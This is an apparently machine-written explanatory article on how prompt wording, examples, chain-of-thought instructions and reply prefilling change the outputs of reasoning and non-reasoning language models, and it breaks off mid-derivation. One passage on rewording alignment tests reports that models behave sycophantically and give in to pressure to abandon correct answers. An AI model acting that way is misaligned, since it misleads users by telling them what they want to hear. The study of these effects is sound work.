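# How strongly prompts and examples affect reasoning and non-reasoning language models, and why some models respond little

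## What does it mean for a language model to be sensitive to its prompt?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The prompt is the text it starts from. A prompt may contain a question, instructions, worked examples, a role for the model to play, or all of these.

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's outputs change when its prompt changes. Models need some sensitivity, since one that gave the same output to every prompt would be useless. But trivial changes can also cause errors, and in several well-studied models a missing colon turned right answers into wrong ones. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, seem on some tests to respond less to such changes than models that answer directly. Whether they do, and why, depends a good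 deal on what one counts as a response to a prompt change.

Every model discussed here splits the prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates those numbers, and no position draws on later ones. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position (the hidden state) yield one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout. Changing a model's behaviour through its input text alone is called prompt conditioning.

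A language model predicts each token from all the text so far, including the tokens it has already written, so a small early difference can affect the rest of the response. If a change of wording makes "Let's" more likely than "B" as the first token, the model will go on to write a worked solution instead of giving only a letter.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may well follow an exam question with another exam question instead of answering it. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) scored the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model by how much its output overlapped with the expected answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model averaged 0.051 before fine-tuning on instructions and answers and 0.479 afterward, largely because it now followed the requested format.

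Post-training is everything developers do to a model after training it to predict text. It usually starts with imitating good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then moves to training on preferences between pairs of answers, then to reinforcement learning. An ordinary instruction-tuned model answers directly, though it may show some working in its answer. A reasoning model also learns to produce separate thinking before its answer, usually through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks final answers and rewards correct ones. Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns this thinking on or off.

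Open model families let researchers compare these types closely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on one such family, describes three kinds of model trained from a single base model: Think, Instruct, and RL-Zero, which gets reinforcement learning without any imitation stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracks these models through each stage of training, along with two other families whose developers released intermediate checkpoints.

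A difference between the Think and Instruct models could come from the thinking or from their training data. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct line starts from the first Think checkpoint rather than the base model, and then trains on about 2.2 million further examples with the reasoning traces removed. The study therefore adds a tighter comparison, in which it runs the Think models with an empty thinking block already filled in. This removes the thinking without changing the weights, but a model that has always thought before answering may behave oddly when it cannot.

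### What can change in a prompt

A cue is any part of the prompt that could shift the answer. The mildest cues are details of wording and format, such as a paraphrase, a capital letter, or numbered options instead of lettered ones. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varies only the character that separates one worked example from the next, and scores still change for models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

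Other changes add content. A prompt may tell the model to reason in writing, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. It may also include worked examples, called demonstrations; a prompt with none is zero-shot and one with several is few-shot. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) tested seven open models with zero-shot, chain-of-thought, and few-shot prompts with chains of thought. A prompt may also assign a persona. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used sixteen personas, drawn from scientific experts, levels of education, character traits and jobs. Finally, a prompt may contain a hint, such as "my professor thinks it is C", or irrelevant text, such as a remark about the weather in an algebra problem.

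Real prompts often differ from one another in several ways at once. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of eight models on the American law-school entrance test, compares a minimal prompt, a prompt for only the letter of the answer, and a prompt that casts the model as an expert instructor and gives it a method for eliminating wrong options. If the last prompt helped, it would be unclear whether the persona or the method was responsible.

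### Two routes from a cue to an answer

Write x for the prompt, z for the thinking and y for the final answer. The probability that a model produces a given piece of thinking and then a given answer is

p(y, z | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The probability that a model writes thinking z and then answer y, given prompt x, is the probability of z given x times the probability of y given both x and z. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any model that writes z before y, however the model works inside. For a model that answers immediately, z is empty and only p(y | x) is left. If a non-reasoning model shows its working before it answers, the working counts as z, even though the model has no separately trained thinking phase.

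The prompt x appears in both factors, so a cue can change the model's reasoning or the answer the model gives after the same reasoning.

Suppose a model reasons soundly on 80% of attempts, and answers correctly 95% of the time after sound reasoning and 30% of the time after unsound reasoning. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82. Suppose the prompt then includes a hint that points to a wrong option. If the hint affects only the reasoning, and sound reasoning falls to 60% of attempts, accuracy drops to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69. If the hint instead affects only the final step from reasoning to answer, and the model now answers correctly 80% of the time after sound reasoning and 25% after unsound reasoning, accuracy also drops to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.69.

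An experimenter can't distinguish these cases from the score alone. Reading the thinking might help, since a model of the latter sort would reason its way to one option and then choose another. The experimenter can also take the thinking that the model wrote under the original prompt, place it after the altered prompt, and check whether the answer still changes. Any change must then come from the prompt's direct effect on the answer, because the thinking is the same.

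The two routes can also cancel each other out. An instruction might improve the model's reasoning but worsen how it states its answer, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that a prompt change did nothing. The formula also doesn't settle whether thinking should make a model less sensitive to its prompt. A model that thinks for a long time might return to the facts of the question and drop a bad hint, or it might build on the hint.

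### Robustness and steerability

Robustness is low sensitivity to prompt changes that should not affect the answer. Steerability is the ability to follow a perspective, role or pattern that the prompt specifies. A model that ignores everything in the prompt except the question is perfectly robust but cannot be steered.

Whether a low sensitivity score is good or bad depends on whether the change to the prompt was meant to affect the answer. A model should give the same answer to an arithmetic problem when a user replaces a colon with a dash. But if the user supplies five examples of an unusual way to label customer complaints, a model that keeps using the usual labels has failed.

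When a prompt assigns a persona, a drop in accuracy can be a fault or a success, depending on what the user wants. Suppose the prompt says "You are a kindergartener" and then poses a problem from a mathematics competition. A tutoring company would want the right answer in simple words, while a novelist would want the wrong answer a child would give. Oh and colleagues therefore treat robustness and fidelity to a role as separate properties. They measure robustness by accuracy, and fidelity by several tests, including one in which a second language model compares two outputs and judges which sounds more like the character.

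### Measuring the response

The simplest measure is the spread: accuracy under the best prompt minus accuracy under the worst. Oh and colleagues use a ratio in its place, the persona stability score:

PSS = minimum accuracy / maximum accuracy

with the minimum and maximum taken over a set of personas. A score of 1 means that all personas gave the same accuracy. The same ratio works for any set of prompts.

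Take two imaginary models, each run under three prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the three prompts | 60, 54, 48% | 97, 96, 95% |
| Spread | 12 points | 2 points |
| PSS | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Error rate, best to worst prompt | 40% to 52% | 3% to 5% |
| Relative rise in errors | 30% | 67% |

Model B is far steadier than model A by spread and by PSS. But B's worst prompt produces two-thirds more errors than its best one, while A's produces less than a third more, so someone who has to correct the errors would call B more sensitive. This discrepancy is due to the ceiling effect, which means that when a test is easy for a model, a prompt change has little room to affect the score.

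The same model can have a much higher PSS on easier questions. The starting model in the training experiments of Oh and colleagues had a PSS of 0.956 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 0.619 on MATH500, a harder set. This matters for comparisons with reasoning models, which tend to score higher on the mathematical tests that researchers like to use. We would expect the stronger model to have a higher PSS even if thinking did nothing for robustness itself. A fair test needs questions on which a change of prompt could plausibly lower both models' scores.

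Accuracy also doesn't show which questions a model gets right. If two prompts each scored 60% on 200 questions but failed on entirely different ones, 160 questions would change from right to wrong or back, while the spread stayed at zero and PSS at a perfect 1. The rate of changed answers, which is the share of questions on which a new prompt produces a different answer, would include these changes. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that in models of up to eight billion parameters, the interaction between the phrasing and the question accounted for 54% of the variability per question. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst across all questions.

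Chance also affects measured accuracy. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% accuracy on 200 questions, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 67%. With 200 questions, Model A's fall from 60% to 54% would be a difference of twelve questions.

Running both prompts on the same questions helps, because a hard batch lowers both scores. The strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If twelve answers went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, the drop is about 3.6 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. If 24 got worse and twelve got better, the net drop is still twelve answers, but it is only about two standard errors.

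Measures based on the best and worst prompts can also overstate sensitivity, because they select the luckiest and unluckiest results. If sixteen personas each had a true accuracy of exactly 60% and were each tested on a different set of 200 questions, the best and worst scores would differ by about twelve points on average through chance alone, and PSS would be about 0.8. Testing every persona on the same questions reduces this gap but does not remove it as long as the model samples its answers at random.

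That randomness can be large. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, ran four instruction-tuned models five times on each question with the same prompt and got more than one answer in 42.3% of cases. The rate at which answers change between prompts therefore needs to be compared with the rate at which they change when the prompt stays the same.

### Large swings in older models

Much of the worry about formatting goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). Sclar, Choi and colleagues wrote a small grammar that generates prompt formats with the same meaning, varying only details such as separators, spacing, capitals and option numbering. They applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the examples and their order fixed. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest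 gap they reported for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

In one task, which involved classifying stereotypes in short passages, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the model's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate this sensitivity. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Formats that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so the choice of format could change which model scored higher.

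Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that reported prompt sensitivity comes mostly from how answers are scored. Common scoring methods compare the probabilities of the answer options or search the output for an exact string, and both can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across twelve prompt templates was 0.28 under conventional scoring. It fell to 0.005 when another language model judged whether each answer was right.

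That large drop does not settle the question. In the same study, human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 graduate-level science questions, and their verdict was the same under all twelve templates for only 52% of the questions. This is a strict standard, since one differing verdict in twelve breaks it, but it shows that a model's overall score can stay steady while its results on many individual questions change. A wrongly formatted answer is also a real failure if other software has to read it. When Mehta asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for strict JSON, a data format, the model wrapped 85.3% of its outputs in code-block markings that the instructions had ruled out. Its measured accuracy was 0.7%, for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of the subject.

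Newer and larger models are less sensitive to format, even without a thinking phase. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) applied formats of the same kind to ten tasks and found an average spread of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, against 16 to 19 for two small open models. On some tasks the large models still varied by eight to ten points. Sadrieh and Štefánik tried several ways of training models of up to eight billion parameters on varied phrasings, but the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40 to 57% of performance with every method. Their main score rewards overlap in wording, so some of that gap may again come from how answers were scored. Because sensitivity tends to fall with size, a small non-reasoning model is a poor baseline for a large reasoning model.

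### Why wording moves the output at all

If two prompts mean the same thing, why do the probabilities differ? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function. Its input is a hidden state h, and its output is the log probability of a particular next token t, for instance the letter of the correct option. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and let Δh = h₁ − h₀. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope there, gives

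log p(t | h₁) − log p(t | h₀) ≈ ∇log p(t | h₀) · Δh

The symbol ∇ is the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes as each number in h changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most the length of the gradient times the length of Δh. If that product is close to zero, the two prompts must give nearly the same probability. This requires either that the function be nearly flat or that the two hidden states be close together.

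Liu and Chu checked this on eleven language models with twelve templates, and compared the results with an image classifier. Through most of the classifier's layers, pictures of the same class drew closer together, which is how such a network gives them the same label. In the language models, equivalent prompts moved further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between them grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the bound rose. This is perhaps unsurprising, since models trained to predict text benefit from keeping track of a passage's style, which helps to predict how it continues.

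In most cases, typing errors separated the hidden states most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Typing errors break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most of the tokens in place.

Liu and Chu also measured how much of the variation in logits came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models. However, some templates end in "Answer:" or request a single letter, and others do neither. A template that invites a full sentence ought to change the first token of the reply. The result concerns how the answer begins, and the model may still choose the same option when the template changes.

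Their causal test was to copy the hidden state from one prompt into the computation for the other at a chosen layer. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability was 2.49, a twelvefold difference in probability. Copying a quarter of the way through the layers cut the gap to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way to 0.73, or about a twofold difference. Some decline is built into the procedure, since copying the whole internal state would make the rest of the computation identical. The test still confirms that the differences between prompts pass through these states.

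The mathematics has its limits. A high upper bound permits a large difference but does not force one, because Δh may point in a direction to which the output hardly responds. A Taylor approximation is also at its most reliable for small steps, and a distance of 70 is not obviously small. Within each model family, though, a higher average bound did go with a higher PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often correctness differs between pairs of prompts. (It too goes by "PSS", confusingly, and there a low value means a steady model.)

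More importantly, the Taylor argument covers only a single next token in models of at most four billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. In a reasoning model, the first token after the prompt only begins the thinking, and thousands more tokens may follow before the answer. The argument gives a reason to expect that wording will slightly change p(z | x) and p(y | x, z) at every step, but not a way to tell whether those changes build up or fade over a long stretch of thinking.

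## Do rewording and small edits change what reasoning models answer?

The choice of prompt made almost no difference to the strongest reasoning models' scores on the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from older tests with each of its three prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last two are small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's thinking.

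| Model | Minimal prompt | Expert with method | Letter only | Pairs of prompts shown equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 3 of 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 0 of 3 |
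| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 0 of 3 |

The study looked for differences with Cochran's Q, a test for several conditions run on the same questions. With three prompts, it comes to

Q = 3 · Σ(Cⱼ − C̄)² / m

where Cⱼ is the number of right answers under prompt j, C̄ is the average of the three numbers, and m is the number of questions that the model got right under some prompts and wrong under others. If the prompts make no difference, Q exceeds 5.99 about one time in twenty. The highest value for any model on the 1,037 questions was 3.56. On a newer test of 77 questions, the 8B distilled model got 41, 46 and 54 right, which gives a Q of 9.2. This effect disappeared on the larger set, so it was probably chance.

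Solving the formula for m with the published figures gives 15 for GPT-5 and close to 400 for the 7B distilled model. The distilled model's score moved by only 1.3 points, yet on more than a third of the questions it was right under one prompt and wrong under another. Much of this variation is probably randomness, since five runs with an unchanged prompt all agreed on only 35% of questions.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The study therefore ran equivalence tests, which ask whether the data rule out a gap of two points or more in either direction. The five strongest models passed for every pair of prompts, and the two small ones passed for none. The 7B model changed so many answers that it would have failed even with identical scores, because the uncertainty on each difference was about 2.6 points either way. (The study's headline counts, which also cover each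 section of the test, are higher than its own breakdown supports for five of the eight models. The table above follows the breakdown.)

With scores this close to 100%, the result can't rule out large relative increases in errors. GPT-5 missed 12 questions (1.2%) with the minimal prompt, so its error rate could have more than doubled and stayed within the two-point margin. On the logical-reasoning questions, the expert prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors from 6 to 16 out of 633 (p = 0.009) and Kimi K2 Thinking's from 14 to 26 (p = 0.046). This is weak evidence that elaborate instructions do harm, because one or two low p-values would not be surprising by chance in sixteen such tests on separate sections. But if the effect is real, it would hardly change overall accuracy.

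The models may also have seen the older questions in training, but that is probably not the main reason for their high scores. The six larger models scored within about three points of these figures on the 77 newer questions, which came out after their training data ended.

A more serious gap is that all eight models reason before they answer, so the study can't show whether reasoning keeps their answers stable. The letter-only prompt suggests one way it might. A non-reasoning model that follows this instruction has to answer without working through the problem, while a reasoning model can work through it first and then give the letter.

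### Comparisons with non-reasoning models

Rewording can make small non-reasoning models less accurate. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing school science questions lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 6 to 10 points. Scores fell in every comparison, although a neutral rewording should help about as often as it hurts. Some paraphrases may have lost information, or the original wording may have been in the models' training data. These models are also far smaller than GPT-5, so the contrast with the law-school results tells us little about whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to rewording.

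In *The Brittle Compass*, Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning and non-reasoning models on the same material. One task was to judge whether Slovak news articles were relevant to migration, and another was to extract the places that people had moved from and to. Each model received three prompts in English and three in Slovak. In each language, one prompt had no examples, one had examples, and one had retrieved material. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

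Harvan and colleagues conclude that the non-reasoning models were more consistent, but some of their figures show the opposite. For theme relevance, they report a range of 0.36 for non-reasoning models and 0.20 for reasoning models. These ranges also pool all the models in each group, so they mix differences between models with differences between prompts. Each model's best score minus its worst is more informative, and can be calculated from the published scores.

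| Spread across six prompts (F1) | Theme relevance | Location extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-reasoning and reasoning | 0.12 and 0.03 | 0.11 and 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 and 0.19 | 0.05 and 0.04 |

Across prompts, the reasoning models' scores varied less than the other models' on theme relevance but more on the other task. The theme relevance result is doubtful. Grok 3 mini, a reasoning model, scored exactly 0.4709 under five of its six prompts, and three other models got the same score at least once. They most likely gave every article the same label, which would keep the score constant but make the labels useless. Human annotators also agreed only weakly on the theme labels, and each score comes from a single run.

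Results for paraphrased prompts are similarly mixed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score robots' performance from images and instructions. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores steadier under paraphrase but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less steady.

### Problems with the measurement

Sometimes a score changes, or stays the same, because of how the experiment collects answers. Manik and Wang found several such cases among their seven open models. Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 1% and 4% on grade-school word problems, depending on the prompt. The scoring program found no answer in 96 to 98% of its replies, but a more lenient search recovered the right answer in about half of those replies. The evaluation capped replies at 512 tokens, and the model's replies averaged about 2,000 characters, or roughly 512 tokens, so it probably reached the limit before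 it finished reasoning.

Manik and Wang's chain-of-thought prompt for multiple-choice questions contradicted itself by telling models to think step by step while forbidding any explanation. When they let four of the models write up to four short steps and put the answer letter on a final line, average accuracy on science questions rose from 58% to 89%.

An error in the data gave the opposite false impression, that Phi-4-Reasoning was almost perfectly robust. In a set of questions about common misconceptions, the right answer was always option A, and the model scored 99.6 to 100% under all three prompts. After Manik and Wang shuffled the options, it scored 0.6 to 10%, well below the 24% that a model would get by always choosing A.

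With these questions corrected, the seven models ranked in a similar order under each prompt, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. Individual scores still varied a lot. On the shuffled questions, Gemma 4 26B scored 60% with the zero-shot prompt, 42% with chain-of-thought and 70% with few-shot. Some of these models may not have been reasoning at length. A smaller Gemma 4 model took an average of 0.15 seconds to answer a science question under the zero-shot prompt, which is enough time to write little more than the answer letter.

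Very low scores can hide sensitivity, just as very high ones can. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to follow rules inside their thinking, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. Six models complied in only 15.6% of cases on average, compared with 57.3% when the same rules applied to reasoning in the visible reply. To check whether the prompt's wording caused the low compliance, they gave three models a second prompt stating explicitly that the reasoning belonged between the thinking tags, but compliance did not change significantly.

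They infer that rewording a prompt has little effect on reasoning models as long as the meaning stays the same. But they tested only one alternative prompt, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially as compliance was too low to fall much further. And if a model ignores an instruction, we should not expect rewording it to matter much.

Rewording also made little difference to some choices without a right answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models questions such as whether they would move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Across 262 prompts and their paraphrases, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the dog, or its equivalent in other prompts, first. The study discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges faulted, so it tested only careful rewording.

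*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compares the effect of wording with that of content. It tested five models that take images as well as text, using five kinds of pressure to abandon a correct answer, each phrased in four ways. On a log-odds scale, the models' tendency to give in varied about twice as much between kinds of pressure as between phrasings, though phrasing still had a considerable effect.

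### Rewording alignment tests

Alignment tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, so there is often less reason to expect scores to hit a ceiling. In a five-day project in 2026, trainee AI safety researchers changed the prompts of three such tests in 26 ways, ranging from typing errors to shifts in tone, and ran them on 14 models. The tests covered honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

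The effects of rewording were mostly inconsistent, and a change that worsened one model's behaviour on one test often did not do so for other models or tests. Changes the researchers expected to matter more did not have clearly larger effects, and more capable models were not steadier overall. Many scores also started close to 0 or 1, which sometimes left little room for rewording to change them.

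Presenting a situation as hypothetical did raise sycophancy. The effect was smaller in more capable models, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. This may not count as mere rewording, since a question about an imagined case may call for a different reply. On the sycophancy test, almost all models' answers also varied more when the wording changed than when the same prompt was repeated. This was less clear on the other two tests.

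The project used only seven base prompts: two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. It ran each original 20 times and each variation four times. Repeating the runs gives a better estimate of how a model responds to those seven prompts, but it can't show whether the same rewording would have a similar effect on other prompts.

### Edits that change the task

A model that hardly responds to paraphrase may be reading for meaning, or it may be paying little attention to the text. To tell these apart, one has to change the meaning. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, did this with 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They edited each problem up to ten times in a row, in one of three ways:

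- **Deletion** removed a tenth of the words at each step.
- **A lexical flip** replaced a word on which the task depends, for instance "max" with "min".
- **Jargon** replaced an ordinary word with an obscure technical one, such as "characters" with "phonemes".

Six models wrote 11,853 programs in response. Ismailov and Asanova ran every program on the tests for the *original* problem, so a program that passes still solves that problem.

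Ismailov and Asanova found that about 85% of programs still passed with 90% of the prompt removed. After a flip, 46% passed, which they take to mean that only 54% reacted to the change. With jargon, 56% passed. They also report that reasoning models reacted less than their non-reasoning counterparts.

The starter code helps explain the deletion result. The edits left it in place, including the function name, and a name like "longestPalindrome" reveals most of the task. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral word, the pass rate fell to 65%. The edits may also have deleted less than 90% of the text. According to their description of the method, each step deletes a tenth of the *remaining* words, so ten steps would leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the text. Most importantly, the test included only the three non-reasoning models, so it provides no evidence about reasoning models.

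The 54% figure for flips probably overstates how well the models adapted. A program that fails the old tests may also be wrong for the new task, and 8 to 15% of programs failed before any edit. The figure also averages over chains of up to ten edits, and pass rates fell as edits accumulated, so the response to a single flip was presumably weaker. But some edits may have left the old solution correct, in which case the program did not need to change.

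The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models is weaker still. To save money, Ismailov and Asanova ran the reasoning models only on flips and jargon, with the function name hidden. After flips, the reasoning models passed the old tests 1.6 points more often than the non-reasoning models, but the difference was not statistically significant. With jargon, the gap was 4.0 points and statistically significant.

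A model that was better at programming would produce the same gap, because it would pass more of the original tests whenever an edit left the task intact. Edits that substitute jargon often seem to leave it intact. One problem asked for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When "characters" was changed to "phonemes", all six models still split the text at its spaces, which is arguably still correct. Two of the three pairs also compare different models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only Claude Sonnet 4 appears both with and without thinking.

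### Memory or inattention?

LeetCode problems and their solutions are all over the internet, so a model may reproduce a memorised solution to a familiar problem, even though it would follow the details of an unfamiliar one. Consistent with this, hiding the function name lowered pass rates by 10 to 21 points across the three kinds of edit and raised the share of programs that reacted to a flip from 54% to 66%.

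But a function name is also part of the prompt. If the text asks for a minimum while the function is called "maxProfit", the prompt contradicts itself, and a sensible programmer might assume the mistake is in the text. The model could follow the name without having memorized the problem.

Reasoning models do badly on altered versions of famous problems, which is stronger evidence that they rely on memory. According to *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), slight changes to the conditions of school-level problems often cut the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high by more than 60%, and long thinking did not seem to help. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a competition problem rewritten so that z is a positive real number. Models such as Qwen3-32B and o3 still treated z as a complex number. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered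 versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but often gave the original solutions to the altered puzzles.

Simple inattention would not explain why these errors so often match the familiar solution. Some direct evidence also shows models processing an edit but still answering as if it were absent. In the segment-counting problem, one reasoning model restated the task with the new word, "morphemes", and then wrote the usual program. More generally, Ismailov and Asanova found that when jargon noticeably changed a reasoning model's written explanation, its program still passed the old tests more than half the time.

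Memory of particular answers can't fully explain these errors, though. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models new questions that looked like riddles but had no trick. The models still looked for a clever interpretation 49.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% for genuine riddles. Because the questions were new, the riddle format itself must have prompted this. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided the error, while each of the others made it on more than a third of the questions.

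To separate memory from inattention, an experiment would need both famous problems and new ones of similar difficulty. Each problem would need two versions that differ by one word, with a neutral function name. The experimenter would run every program on the tests for both versions to distinguish programs that solve the wrong version from those that are simply broken.

If careless reading causes the errors, models should confuse the original and edited versions about as often for new problems as for famous ones, and in both directions. If memory causes them, models should mostly err by giving the famous solution to the edited version of a famous problem, and rarely do the reverse. For example, if models solved the wrong version for 30% of edited famous problems and 3% of new ones, careless reading could account for only about a tenth of the failures on famous problems.

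*MatheMagic* (2025) already does part of this. It makes up new rules of arithmetic at test time, shows the model examples, and counts how often the model's answers are correct under the ordinary rules instead. Even Qwen2.5 32B, one of the larger models in the study, went back to ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain. But the study doesn't show how often the same models would misapply a new rule that doesn't conflict with a familiar one. The new problems in the proposed experiment would measure that.

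The experiment should also include a prompt stating that the wording is deliberate, because a model may reasonably treat "minimum" as a typo in a problem known for asking about a maximum. If this statement removed most of the errors, those errors would have come from misinterpreting the user's intent rather than from misreading the edit.

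## Does it matter whether the prompt tells a model to think step by step?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that large language models solved more reasoning problems when the worked examples in the prompt showed the reasoning. Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Mostly the largest models of the time improved, and most models with under ten billion parameters did worse with Wei and colleagues' method.

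In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report from June 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested whether the instruction was still worth including. They used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Five non-reasoning models and three reasoning models answered each question 25 times per condition. In one condition the prompt ended with "Think step by step." In another it told the model to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking.

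Among the non-reasoning models, the step-by-step instruction raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. Accuracy changed less for the reasoning models, rising 3.1 points for o4-mini and 2.9 for o3-mini and falling 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The instruction did make the reasoning models take 20–80% longer to reply, or roughly 10 to 20 extra seconds. The non-reasoning models took 35–600% longer, but their replies were much faster to begin with. These times cover the whole reply, so the extra time may have gone into writing a longer explanation rather than more thinking. Measuring only accuracy would make the reasoning models look nearly insensitive to the instruction, even though it changed how they responded.

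Telling a model to think step by step can also make it less consistent, even when its average accuracy rises. Meincke and colleagues counted the questions that a model got right on all 25 attempts. With the step-by-step instruction, this count fell by 34 out of 198 questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though its average accuracy went up, and by 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The measure is strict, because a model that gets a question right 98% of the time has only about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of getting it right 25 times in a row. Written reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and a single wrong answer in 25 attempts is enough to remove an easy question from the count.

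### Asking for what the model already does

The gains are probably small because reasoning models already think step by step. The instruction helped older models by getting them to write z, the working that comes before the answer, when they otherwise wrote none. A reasoning model writes z with or without the instruction. One condition of the Wharton experiment included a request not to think, but that request doesn't switch off the model's thinking phase, so the model probably still thought in that condition, only slightly less than when told to think step by step.

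Non-reasoning models showed a similar pattern. In a third condition, Meincke and colleagues added no instruction, and many recent models worked through the problem anyway. Asking those models to do so had little effect. The comparison is imperfect because this condition also dropped the required answer format, but it suggests that whether a model reasons without being asked matters more than whether its developer calls it a reasoning model.

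If the instruction is redundant only because the model is already thinking, it should matter again when someone turns thinking off. *Thinking Inertia*, a study described below, found that it does, at least for the model's behaviour.

### How a model comes to supply its own cue

A model may reason without being asked because of the first two tokens of its reply, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026).

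They worked with base models and left the weights unchanged. Instead, they used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. They listed the twenty openings the model was most likely to produce, sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 practice problems, and kept the opening whose continuations agreed most on the final answers. They didn't use the correct answers to choose it.

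For Olmo-3-7B, the opening that worked best was a full stop and two line breaks, followed by "Okay". It contains no instruction or example, yet it raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, from 42% to 78%. A version of the same base model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

Longer replies explain only part of this. Olmo's replies grew from an average of about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but some other openings produced replies twice that length and scored worse than no opening. The good opening also kept its advantage when the researchers cut all replies off at the same length.

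Write c for the opening and r for the rest of the reply. The chain rule gives

p(c, r | x) = p(c | x) · p(r | x, c)

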